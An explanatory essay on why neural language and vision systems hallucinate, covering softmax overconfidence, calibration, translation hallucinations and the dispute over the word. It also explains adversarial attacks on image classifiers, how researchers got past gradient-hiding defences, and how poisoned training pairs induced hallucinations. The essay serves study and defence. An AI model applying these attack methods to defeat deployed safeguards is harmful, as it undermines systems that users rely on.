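# Why hallucination in neural language and vision systems has been hard to fix, and how it came to be treated as a reliability problem

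## What is a hallucination, and how do neural networks produce their output?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a confident output that neither the system's input nor the facts support. A chatbot hallucinates when it gives a specific but wrong date of birth. Captioning software hallucinates when it mentions a dog in its description of a photograph that contains none. Both are neural networks, which are programs that compute their output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure tunes these parameters on examples. Engineers choose the examples and the procedure, but they do not write rules for what a dog looks like or when to give no answer.

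Researchers borrowed the word "hallucination" loosely from psychology and use it for different things. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers on text with the word in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Elsewhere in the literature, the word covers faulty reasoning and even answers that express doubt. Of the 24 first authors who replied to a survey, 23 wanted to distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

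### From pixels to percentages

An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. A photograph enters it as a grid of numbers, the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. Layer after layer multiplies those numbers by parameters and adds up the results, until the last layer produces one score for each class. Engineers call this score a logit. It can be any number, negative ones included, so it is hard to read on its own. The softmax function converts the scores $z$ into shares of a whole:

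$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, then divides each result by the total to get shares that add up to one. The class with the largest share is the classifier's output, and people usually read that share as its confidence.

In this example, a classifier assigns each of two pictures to one of three classes. The scores are invented, but a real system does the same arithmetic.

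| Picture | Step | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Score | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| | Exponential | 20.09 | 2.72 | 1.22 |
| | Share | 83.6% | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| A teapot | Score | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| | Exponential | 4.48 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| | Share | 73% | 18% | 9% |

The teapot belongs to none of the classes, but the network still labels it a cat, at 73%, because the percentages have to add up to 100%. Softmax, the last step, depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting ten from each of the teapot's scores would leave the percentages unchanged. Very low scores for every class might have been a sign that none of them fits, but softmax loses that information when it converts the scores to percentages.

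The exponential also exaggerates differences between scores. Raising the cat's score from 3 to 4 increases its share from 84% to 93%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed that a network can give high percentages even to meaningless input. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, then fed it random noise. It gave its chosen digit an average share of 91% on the noise, compared with 86% on real digits that it misread. The percentages were poor probabilities, but they ranked outputs from safer to riskier fairly well. A randomly chosen digit that the network read correctly had a higher share than a randomly chosen misread one about 97% of the time.

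Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give a mathematical reason why networks can be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. They studied networks built from a very common component, the ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a straight-line function in each. Far enough out in almost any direction, the input stays in one region, so the gaps between the class scores keep growing with distance and softmax pushes the probability of one class towards 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values are bounded, but the overconfidence it describes is a property of the network's design. An older kind of network, which scores an input by its closeness to the training examples,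 instead moves towards equal probabilities for all classes.

### From scores to sentences

A language model ends in the same step as the classifier, but with a vocabulary in place of the classes. Software first breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a score for every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. "All" scores 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5, and softmax turns these into 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and it can produce a whole essay by repeating these steps. Every token, including any wrong one, becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow.

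Choosing a token from these probabilities is a separate step. Always taking the most likely token produces dull, repetitive text, so most systems sample, which means they pick a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. In this example, they would pick "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time. Before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the system divides them by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 59%, and at 0.1 it rises to 95%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the output more repeatable, but it does not make it more accurate if the most likely continuation is false, because the system then produces that falsehood nearly every time.

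These percentages measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, not how likely a statement is to be true, though the two are often correlated. In the textbook's example, "Charles" and then "Darwin" are likely continuations of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. Unlike the three-class classifier, the language model can produce "I don't know," because that is also a string of tokens, provided that training has made it a likely continuation.

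Tokens can also cause errors. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Such a model receives the word in chunks, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

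### What pretraining and post-training change

The parameters get most of their content from pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. The August 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. At each position, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.82 if the right word was "all" and the model gave it 44%, and 2.53 if the right word was "that" and the model gave it 8%. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats.

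A model learns a lot about the world this way, because knowing who wrote *A Room of One's Own* helps it predict the words "Virginia Woolf". But the penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the text, so the model is trained to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model is still trained to predict tokens, now on requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, judges, usually people, mark which of two responses is better, and training raises the probability of the preferred kind, often through reinforcement learning (training by reward). Newer systems add reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training removes some of the errors that a model copies from its corpus,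 such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It can also make the model more or less likely to output "I don't know", depending on what the rewards favour.

### Three failures that share the name

Suppose someone changes the pixels of the cat photograph so slightly that a person still sees the same cat, but the scores change from 3.0, 1.0 and 0.2 to 1.0, 4.0 and 0.2. The classifier now outputs "dog" at 93%. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, meaning an input deliberately altered to make a model produce the wrong output. WIRED was describing this failure in March 2018 when it reported that AI had a hallucination problem.

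Systems can also fail without an attacker, by misreporting an ordinary document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an article stating that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the FDA rejected it. The equivalent for pictures is object hallucination, in which a description names something not in the image. A model's confidence does not reliably warn of such errors. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that handle both images and text assigned close to 100% confidence to absent objects.

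A model can also make a false statement about the world when it has no document or picture to describe. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular models for the title of his dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong.

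Researchers describe the summary and the birthday with the terms faithfulness, which is agreement with the source the system received, and factuality, which is agreement with the world. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines each without reference to the other, and an output can have one without the other. A summary that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful but false. If a summary instead adds a true fact that isn't in the article, it is unfaithful even though everything in it may be true. Neither is a hallucination in the strict sense, since the input supports the mistake and the facts support the addition, but a test of faithfulness alone will count the true addition as an error.

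Kim and colleagues trace how the word "hallucination" first meant unfaithfulness to a source, in early work on summarising and translation, and later came to include falsehoods about the world, in work on large language models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, sorts hallucinations in language models into these two types. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) instead follows researchers who would exclude factuality from the definition, because checking it requires an outside authority, whereas anyone can compare a response with the evidence the model should have used. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the division confuses where an error comes from with the test that exposes it. This seems right, since a wrong birthday fails the factuality test whether the training data lacked the date or the model failed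 to retrieve it, and the two cases call for different remedies.

### Calibration and abstention

"Confident" has two meanings in this literature. For Kim and colleagues a response is confident if its wording expresses no doubt. The other meaning is numerical, and calibration belongs to it. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of 100 predictions made at 0.8, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it, 80 should be correct. In symbols, for every level of confidence $p$,

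$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Weather forecasters face the same standard. Among the days with a 30% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 30%.

Nothing in this requires the system to be right often. Take a model that answers 1,000 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 30% | 500 | 150 | 350 |
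| All | 1,000 | 510 | 490 |

A model can be perfectly calibrated even though 49% of its answers are wrong. A second model that attaches 95% confidence to each of its 1,000 answers and gets 800 right is overconfident, but only 20% of its answers are wrong. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. The first model scores 0 and the second 0.15. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that calibration forces a pretrained model to produce some falsehoods about certain kinds of fact.

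Calibration has differed between generations of neural networks. Guo and colleagues found the image classifiers of 2017 overconfident, unlike those of a decade earlier. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer ones were underconfident on familiar kinds of image. One of these, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of a standard test set correctly, with a calibration error of 0.094. Dividing its scores by a single well-chosen temperature cut that error to 0.016 without changing the ranking of the classes, and so without changing the accuracy. On badly corrupted images, though, the same correction could make calibration worse.

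In language models, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy arises in post-training. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but matched it less well after reinforcement learning.

Good confidence figures make it possible for a model to abstain, that is, to decline to answer or to output "I don't know". If the model in the table abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, it answers 500 questions and gets 140 wrong. That is 28% of the answers it gives, or 14% of the questions it received, and either figure could be called the hallucination rate. It also withholds 150 correct answers. Raising the threshold to 90% leaves only 20 errors but withholds 330 correct answers. The overconfident model gives every answer the same 95% confidence, so no threshold can separate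 its 200 wrong answers from the rest. Calibration alone would not fix this, because relabeling every answer 80% would make the model perfectly calibrated but leave its errors just as hard to pick out.

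## What did the 2018 press report call a hallucination problem?

Tom Simonite's WIRED article *AI Has a Hallucination Problem That's Proving Tough to Fix*, published on 9 March 2018, used "hallucination problem" to refer to sabotage with adversarial examples in pictures, text and sound. Researchers had no dependable way to prevent it at the time. The article did not cover invented facts, such as made-up birthdays and dissertation titles.

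### The skiers and the dog

Simonite's main example was a photograph of two men on skis, altered by Anish Athalye, a first-year graduate student at MIT. The day before publication, Google's Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labeling service, labeled it "dog" with 91% certainty. Fortune (2017) had covered the same trick in December. Without access to the service's code, the MIT team changed the picture pixel by pixel, too slightly for a person to notice, until the label changed. WIRED also mentioned attacks that made stop signs invisible to software, and a harmless-sounding recording that speech software transcribed as a command to open "evil dot com".

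The article reported that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted 11 papers in January 2018 on resisting or detecting such attacks. Three days after the announcement, Athalye published a webpage reporting that he and two Berkeley researchers, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, had broken seven of the defences, including work from Google, Amazon and Stanford. "A creative attacker can still get around all these defenses," he told WIRED. Researchers disputed some details, but the two defence researchers who commented did not contest the main point. Bo Li, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley and co-author of one of the papers, said the attack had revealed problems that she and her colleagues needed to take into account. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon, co-author of another, hadn't examined the analysis closely but found it plausible that attackers could evade every existing defence.

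Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, who had studied the security of machine learning for about a decade and had no part in the study, blamed the field's lack of "a methodological approach to evaluate security". He said it lacked one because machine-learning researchers tend to trust one another, whereas security researchers start from suspicion. He and Athalye both wanted the field to adopt the tougher testing habits of security research. Biggio expected software that detects malicious programs to be easier to protect, because a malicious program still has to work, which limits how its author can disguise it. He expected systems that process photographs to be much harder to protect, because the natural world is so varied and each image contains so many pixels.

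Li thought a deeper cause was that "a deep neural network is very different from a human brain". People also fall for optical illusions. Simonite cited a Google paper whose doctored pictures led both software and people to mistake cats for dogs, though people did so only when they saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second. Li said that people who look for longer consider how the parts of an image relate to each other, such as the features of a face. She expected software with a more human view of the world to be harder to fool, and her group had begun working with neuroscientists and biologists. Simonite reported no experiment that supported this expectation, so it is best read as a research programme.

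The word "hallucination" was Simonite's own, and none of the researchers he quoted used it. Earlier press reports had used it too. Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* had described such an attack on a driverless car as "a kind of a hallucination", and a December 2017 WIRED story, excerpted on Slashdot, called adversarial examples "hallucinations for algorithms". There is a separate dispute over whether a fooled classifier really detects something absent or responds to patterns in the pixels that people miss.

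None of the researchers in the 2018 article calls this a reliability problem, and the word "reliability" does not appear in it. Biggio talked about security, and the trust he mentioned was between colleagues. Simonite uses the word "trustworthy" once, to report what Li thinks self-driving cars, voice assistants and content filters need to be. Security and reliability are measured differently. One successful attack is enough to show that an opponent can force an error, but judging reliability requires knowing how often errors occur in ordinary use and whether anyone can foresee them. The article offered little evidence on either, since the attacks had so far happened only in laboratory experiments.

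### Nonsense in, fluent English out

By the next morning the linguist Mark Liberman had published a reply, Language Log's *AI hallucinations* (2018). Simonite's examples all involved inputs that someone had adjusted step by step to produce a chosen wrong result. Liberman pointed out that Google's translation service produced spectacular output without any such adjustment, from random strings of vowels, the Vietnamese alphabet, one Japanese character typed repeatedly, or random banging on a Thai keyboard. Readers of the blog had collected examples for about a year. In one of them, from Language Log's *Elephant semifics* (2017), a single repeated Japanese character produced a sort of poem about "inevulatory seeds" and a "crown of cowpea".

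Liberman thought the quirk was fairly harmless in itself and easy to block, but he was worried by the general weakness it pointed to, which was that such systems "lack common sense". The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum had made the same complaint in a talk that Liberman wrote up a few weeks earlier in Language Log's *Easy going crazy* (2018). When given nonsense far from anything in its training data, the translator returned something halfway sensible instead of flagging the input as nonsense.

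Liberman had sketched the mechanism in April 2017, in the Language Log post *Electric sheep*, after his fellow linguist Geoffrey Pullum asked why the output was so erratic. Eighteen to 24 repetitions of a two-character Thai sequence all came out as "This is how it is supposed to be", but 25 gave something different. Liberman answered that a network which repeatedly feeds its own results back into itself is prone to this kind of instability, especially on input unlike its training data. He thought a filter for very unlikely input would stop most of it, but he was not confident that ordinary input was safe. A commenter on his 2018 post gave an example of an ordinary sentence going wrong. Google Translate had rendered the Hungarian for "Vizslas are the aristocrats of the dog world" with "aquariums" in place of "vizslas".

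An engineer who worked on Siri, Apple's voice assistant, defended the behaviour in the same comments. She wrote that Siri picks up background noise and tries to interpret it, and that nobody could train it to recognise every possible piece of gibberish. She added that an assistant that sometimes responds oddly is better than one that ignores a command it only partly understood. Liberman replied that nobody trains people on every piece of gibberish either, and they manage by saying "Excuse me, what did you say?" He wanted the assistant to abstain in such cases. Her second point is the stronger one, because an assistant that abstains also withholds some correct responses.

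In July 2018 Motherboard reported a case that had spread on Reddit. When users typed "dog" 19 times and asked Google to translate it from Maori into English, they got a prophecy about the Doomsday Clock and the return of Jesus. Alexander Rush, who studied machine translation at Harvard, explained that nearly all the training examples look like human language, so the system learns to produce output that does too, "at all costs". When the input is very unlike those examples, the system can at best produce fluent text unrelated to it. It is in the same position as the three-class classifier shown a teapot, except that its only available labels are English sentences. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies suggested that the prophecy might reflect training on the Bible, which exists in many languages, because little translated text exists in Maori or Somali. Google would not say whether it had used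 the Bible.

### One inserted word

A group at Google found the same kind of failure using normal sentences with one extra word, inputs that fell between Liberman's gibberish and Athalye's carefully engineered ones. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". (Later papers cite the study under the name of another of its four authors, Katherine Lee.) The group considered these translations a problem because they disturb users' trust and a simple search can find them.

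The blogger anwarvic describes the search in *Hallucination*. The researchers built a recurrent network, the type of translation model Google then used, which reads a sentence one token at a time and keeps a running summary. They had it translate German sentences from a standard test set into English and scored each translation against a human one by counting shared words and, with slightly less weight, shared pairs of words. They dropped sentences that scored 0.09 or less, because an inserted token can't ruin a translation that is already bad. Into each remaining sentence they inserted one common, rare or mid-frequency token or a punctuation mark, placing it at the beginning, at the end, just before the end or at a random place in the middle. Then they compared the new translation with the model's original one. They counted a hallucination if the overlap score was 0.01 or below, which meant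 the two translations shared almost no words.

The researchers could produce a hallucination for 73% of the sentences when the model always chose the most likely next token. The figure fell to 48% with beam search, which keeps several candidate translations going and picks the best at the end. Some hallucinations were grammatical English unrelated to the source sentence. Others repeated themselves in a loop, stayed mostly in German or broke off early. A very small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, could be made to hallucinate on only 15% of the sentences, even though its ordinary translations were slightly worse.

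These percentages give the share of sentences for which a search through many insertions found at least one that caused a hallucination. They therefore measure how easily someone looking for a failure can find one. A single stray word typed into a sentence would have caused a hallucination far less often.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried remedies. Only one clearly helped, which was doubling the training data by adding a perturbed copy of every sentence. But anwarvic reports that this worked only for the types of token and the positions covered in training, so an attacker could still try others. A network designed so that it could not behave chaotically hallucinated significantly more, which suggests that instability was not the whole cause.

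This study joins the two meanings of the word, because a small deliberate change to the input, as in an adversarial attack, leads to fluent text that the source does not support, as in a chatbot's error. Such a change could also happen by accident. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) lists misspellings and wrong capital letters among the triggers. That survey of translation errors treats these cases as a lack of robustness and separates them from "natural" hallucinations, which are rare and appear with no change to the input. It also warns that hallucinations can compromise the "safety and reliability" of translation systems, whereas Simonite's article did not use the term "reliability".

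Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that adding one word could do so much damage because models had memorised some of their training sentences. They trained ten models on different random parts of a German–English collection and measured how much better the models translated each sentence if it had been in their training data. A large difference means that the models had memorised the sentence rather than learned to translate sentences like it. They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others, and added each of 30 common words in turn to the front, the position where the 2018 study had found that an added word most reliably caused hallucinations. Of the memorised sentences, 51 produced at least one hallucination, compared with one of the random sentences. The gap depends a good deal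 on how memorisation is measured, and it narrowed to 8 against 4 when they used a cruder test, whether the output exactly matched the reference translation.

The researchers attributed natural hallucinations to bad training data and tested this by adding some. They added 21,000 wrongly paired sentences, about 12% of the total, in four different patterns. A model trained without them correctly translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to be avoided in future. A model whose extra data paired the same few English sentences with thousands of unrelated German ones translated it as a football player's remark about a victory. When the extra data instead paired many unrelated English sentences with the same few German ones, the output was repetitive text about the United States. According to anwarvic, the models' average scores on the ordinary test set barely changed, so those scores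 alone would not have revealed the problem.

### How the word reached chatbots

In computer vision, hallucination had once been something engineers wanted. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, set out to build a network that would clean up fingerprints by removing the gaps that sweat pores leave in the ridges and the false bridges between ridges. In the first of two planned stages, which he called "hallucination", a network turned random input into clean, plausible fingerprint patterns. In the second, he would modify the network so that a real, noisy print led to the nearest clean pattern. He did not fully achieve the second stage for two-dimensional images. The later fault resembles the behavior of a system with only the first stage, which produces convincing output whatever input it receives.

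Baker and Kanade (1999), in *Hallucinating Faces*, used the word for sharpening pictures. Their algorithm learned what faces usually look like and used this to enlarge blurry ones by a factor of four to eight in each direction, from as few as two or three images. The enlarged picture has 16 to 64 times as many pixels, and the extra ones are "in effect, hallucinated". Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, describe how this positive sense also covered filling in missing parts of images and generating new ones, before a negative sense took hold in vision and language. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) cites them for a history that begins with distorted or fabricated details in generated images and omits the earlier positive sense.

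By the middle of the 2010s people were applying the word "hallucination" to text. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used it to describe how a small network trained on Wikipedia had invented a web link. Translation researchers took up the word next, followed by chatbot makers. When Meta released BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned that the chatbot was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true", close to the sense most people now know. In November 2022 Meta put a similar warning on Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew the model two days later. ChatGPT appeared at the end of that month, newspapers began using the word for its mistakes, and in 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary added the new meaning. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) recounts a case from April 2025 in which lawyers for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude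 models, used Claude to format legal citations, and it introduced errors that came to light in court. The case shows how far the word had moved from doctored photographs, since the errors occurred without any attack on the system.

### The dispute over the word

The most common objection to the term "hallucination" is that it describes an experience. A person who hallucinates sees or hears something with no outside cause, but a language model doesn't see or hear. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Mills and Angell therefore call the term an anthropomorphic misnomer that wrongly suggests a humanlike mind. Hardly anyone disputes that a model's errors differ from human hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues agree that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience", but they still use the word.

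Several critics prefer "confabulation", including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, and Smith and colleagues. Doctors use the word for patients, often with brain damage, who produce false memories without meaning to deceive. It fits a chatbot better than "hallucination" in one respect, because it describes statements rather than perceptions, but it is still a term for a disorder of the human mind. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) points out that language models have no consciousness or subjective experience, which counts against applying either word literally.

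Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, take their term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter is someone who does not care whether what they say is true. They argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit because ChatGPT cannot care about truth and its makers designed it to produce text that looks like a true-or-false statement. They think "hallucination" misleads the public and policymakers into believing that the system is misdescribing something it "sees". In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American, they add that the label applies even when the output is true. This is hard to fault as a description of how the text is produced, but it makes the word useless for counting errors, because it would apply equally to a model that was right 99% of the time and one that was right half the time.

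It is also no less anthropomorphic. Gunkel and Coghlan made that point in 2025, as *Hallucinating with AI* reports, but they still defended the use of metaphors and judged "hallucinate" and "confabulation" more apt than "bullshit". Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three. They argue that chatbots should not be compared to the human mind, even loosely, because none of these metaphors helps anyone understand why a chatbot gets a fact wrong.

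In United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that the word makes an ordinary prediction error sound mysterious, encourages people to imagine a flawed mind, and excuses developers by presenting a foreseeable fault as a quirk of the machine. He also believes that it slows progress towards "more reliable AI systems". The point about blame has some force, since companies can foresee these errors and still choose to release the products. He offers no evidence that the word slows progress, and a counterexample is the work of Kalai and colleagues, who use it while analysing hallucination as a statistical error, much as he recommends. One of his suggested replacements, "model confabulation", also comes from psychiatric vocabulary.

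The main argument for keeping the term "hallucination" is that it is already widely used. *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) records Marcus's objection and the dissatisfaction of Christopher Manning, a leading researcher on language processing, but keeps the term. This is reasonable if writers define it, but the survey of 91 papers found that they often fail to define it consistently with one another.

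Kim and colleagues, who carried out that survey, use "hallucination" for the whole class of errors and draw on psychology to divide it into two types. They call an error a "confabulation" if the model's output stays wrong whatever one changes without retraining it. In a "semantic illusion", the relevant information is available but the model still gets the answer wrong. The name comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Whether or not the comparison with people holds, an engineer can test for the difference by varying the prompt or the way the model generates its answer. If some variation yields the right answer, the model did not need new facts.

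## Why can image classifiers be made to see things that are not there?

The changes that made the classifier label two skiers a "dog" were each too small to notice, but there were a great many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, enters the network as 150,528 numbers. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), having that many inputs is enough to make even a very simple classifier vulnerable to such changes.

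### How tiny changes add up

Their argument starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the picture by a parameter called a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose someone changes every number by the same tiny amount, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then pushes the score up. If the amount is $\epsilon$, the average size of a weight is $m$ and the picture contains $n$ numbers, the score rises by

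$$\epsilon \, m \, n$$

Most image files store brightness in 256 steps, so the smallest change they can record is 1/255 of the full range, or about 0.004. With an invented average weight of 0.01, one such change moves the score by only 0.00004. The total depends on the size of the picture and on whether the changes follow the weights:

| Picture | Numbers in it | Rise in score if all changes follow the weights | Typical shift if directions are random |
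|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.015 |

Random changes mostly cancel out, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of $n$. In the cat picture from the softmax example, adding 5.9 to the dog's score without changing the others would raise the dog's share from 11% to 98%, while adding 0.015 would leave it at 11%. This is why a classifier can work despite ordinary camera noise and still fail when changes of the same size all push the score in the same direction.

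Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were large, a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits easily.

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so Goodfellow and colleagues used its gradient instead. For each number in the picture, the gradient gives how steeply the training penalty rises if that number increases slightly. Training software already computes gradients to adjust the parameters. With this method, they made a deeper network misread 89.4% of altered digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%. They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly. They thought this near-linearity also explained why different networks often misread the same altered picture.

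The second step of the argument, that networks are nearly linear, has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its altered version did not lie in the same region of inputs where the network computes a single linear function, and that the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) adds that attacks made in many small steps work better than those made in a single large one, which is hard to explain if the network is nearly linear. Small changes can still add up in a nonlinear network, but the linear argument doesn't explain why the harmful directions exist.

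### Defences that hid the gradient

Attackers usually find those directions with the gradient, so an obvious defence is to make the gradient useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the study behind WIRED's report, examined nine new defences from that year's ICLR conference whose designers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, some unintentionally, which the paper calls obfuscating it. The researchers' attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

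| Method | What it does | Hides the gradient? | Accuracy left under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each brightness into a row of on/off values | Yes | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | Yes | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network at random | Yes | 0% |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads the picture at random | Yes | 0% |
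| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags pictures with unusual distances to their neighbours | Yes | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Uses a second network to "clean" the picture | Yes | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Swaps the picture for a similar one from an image generator | Yes | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the network on altered pictures | No | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds altered pictures made for an earlier network | No | 15% |

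The percentages were measured on different sets of pictures, with different limits on how much the attack could change them, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Defense-GAN failed only partially. It offered no protection in principle, but imperfections in how it worked stopped the attack more than half the time.

Hiding the gradient fails because the altered pictures that fool the network still exist. The defence only removes the usual directions for finding them, and an attacker can get good enough directions in other ways. If one step of the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker can compute one from a smooth approximation of that step. If the defence is random, the attacker can average over many random draws. The designers of random resizing had dismissed a stronger attack of this kind as "computationally impossible", but it reduced their network's accuracy from 32.8% to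 zero.

Goodfellow helped design thermometer encoding to break the linearity that he blamed for adversarial examples. Combined with adversarial training, it scored 80% against its designers' own attack. Athalye and colleagues used a stronger attack and cut the score to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieved alone. The network had trained only against a weaker attack.

The "seven" in WIRED's report is therefore the six complete failures plus the partial one. The study covered nine papers and set aside three more, two because they offered mathematical proofs and one because its designers claimed their method would resist only attackers who cannot inspect the network. That makes 12 papers, while WIRED counted 11, and neither account explains the difference. Seven of nine is the fairer figure, because the study did not test the papers it set aside. The two methods that did not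 hide the gradient performed as their designers had claimed, although those claims were modest.

The study also gave the field some of the testing method that Biggio had found missing. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes, for instance, should succeed every time, because it can replace the whole picture. If it doesn't, the attack has got stuck, and the defence's good score means little. Similarly, random guessing should not find failures that a gradient-based search missed. Even with these checks, no number of failed attacks can prove a network robust.

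### Too many dimensions, or too little data

Several theories attribute adversarial examples to the number of dimensions in an image, one for each number that encodes it, because most points in a space with thousands of dimensions lie close to some boundary between classes. But fragile and robust networks can receive the same 3,072 numbers, so input size cannot explain why one network resists attack better than another.

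Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli instead studied the set of all pictures that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the set for "cat", they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network's confidence in "cat" passed 90%. The resulting pictures looked like static. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the pictures varied in. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, the pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about ten for real photographs of one class.

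A set of pictures that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture, including pictures of dogs. In a simplified model, the researchers calculated the squared distance from a random picture to sets with different numbers of dimensions. The result was about 500 for a set with few dimensions, which is roughly the squared distance between two random pictures. It fell to about 50 for a set that extended in every dimension.

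They found the same thing in CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Pictures that scored highly for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise and varied in more than 135,000 directions, as did pictures that scored highly for a string of random letters.

The theory predicts that robust networks have smaller sets, and across 18 networks they did. Even the most robust networks' sets still had about 250 dimensions by the same measure. Some samples looked like a recognisable horse, dog or deer, but only in these networks' smallest sets. The correlation is good evidence that robustness and smaller sets go together, but it doesn't show which, if either, causes the other. Nearly all the robust networks had some form of adversarial training, which could have shrunk the sets and improved robustness separately.

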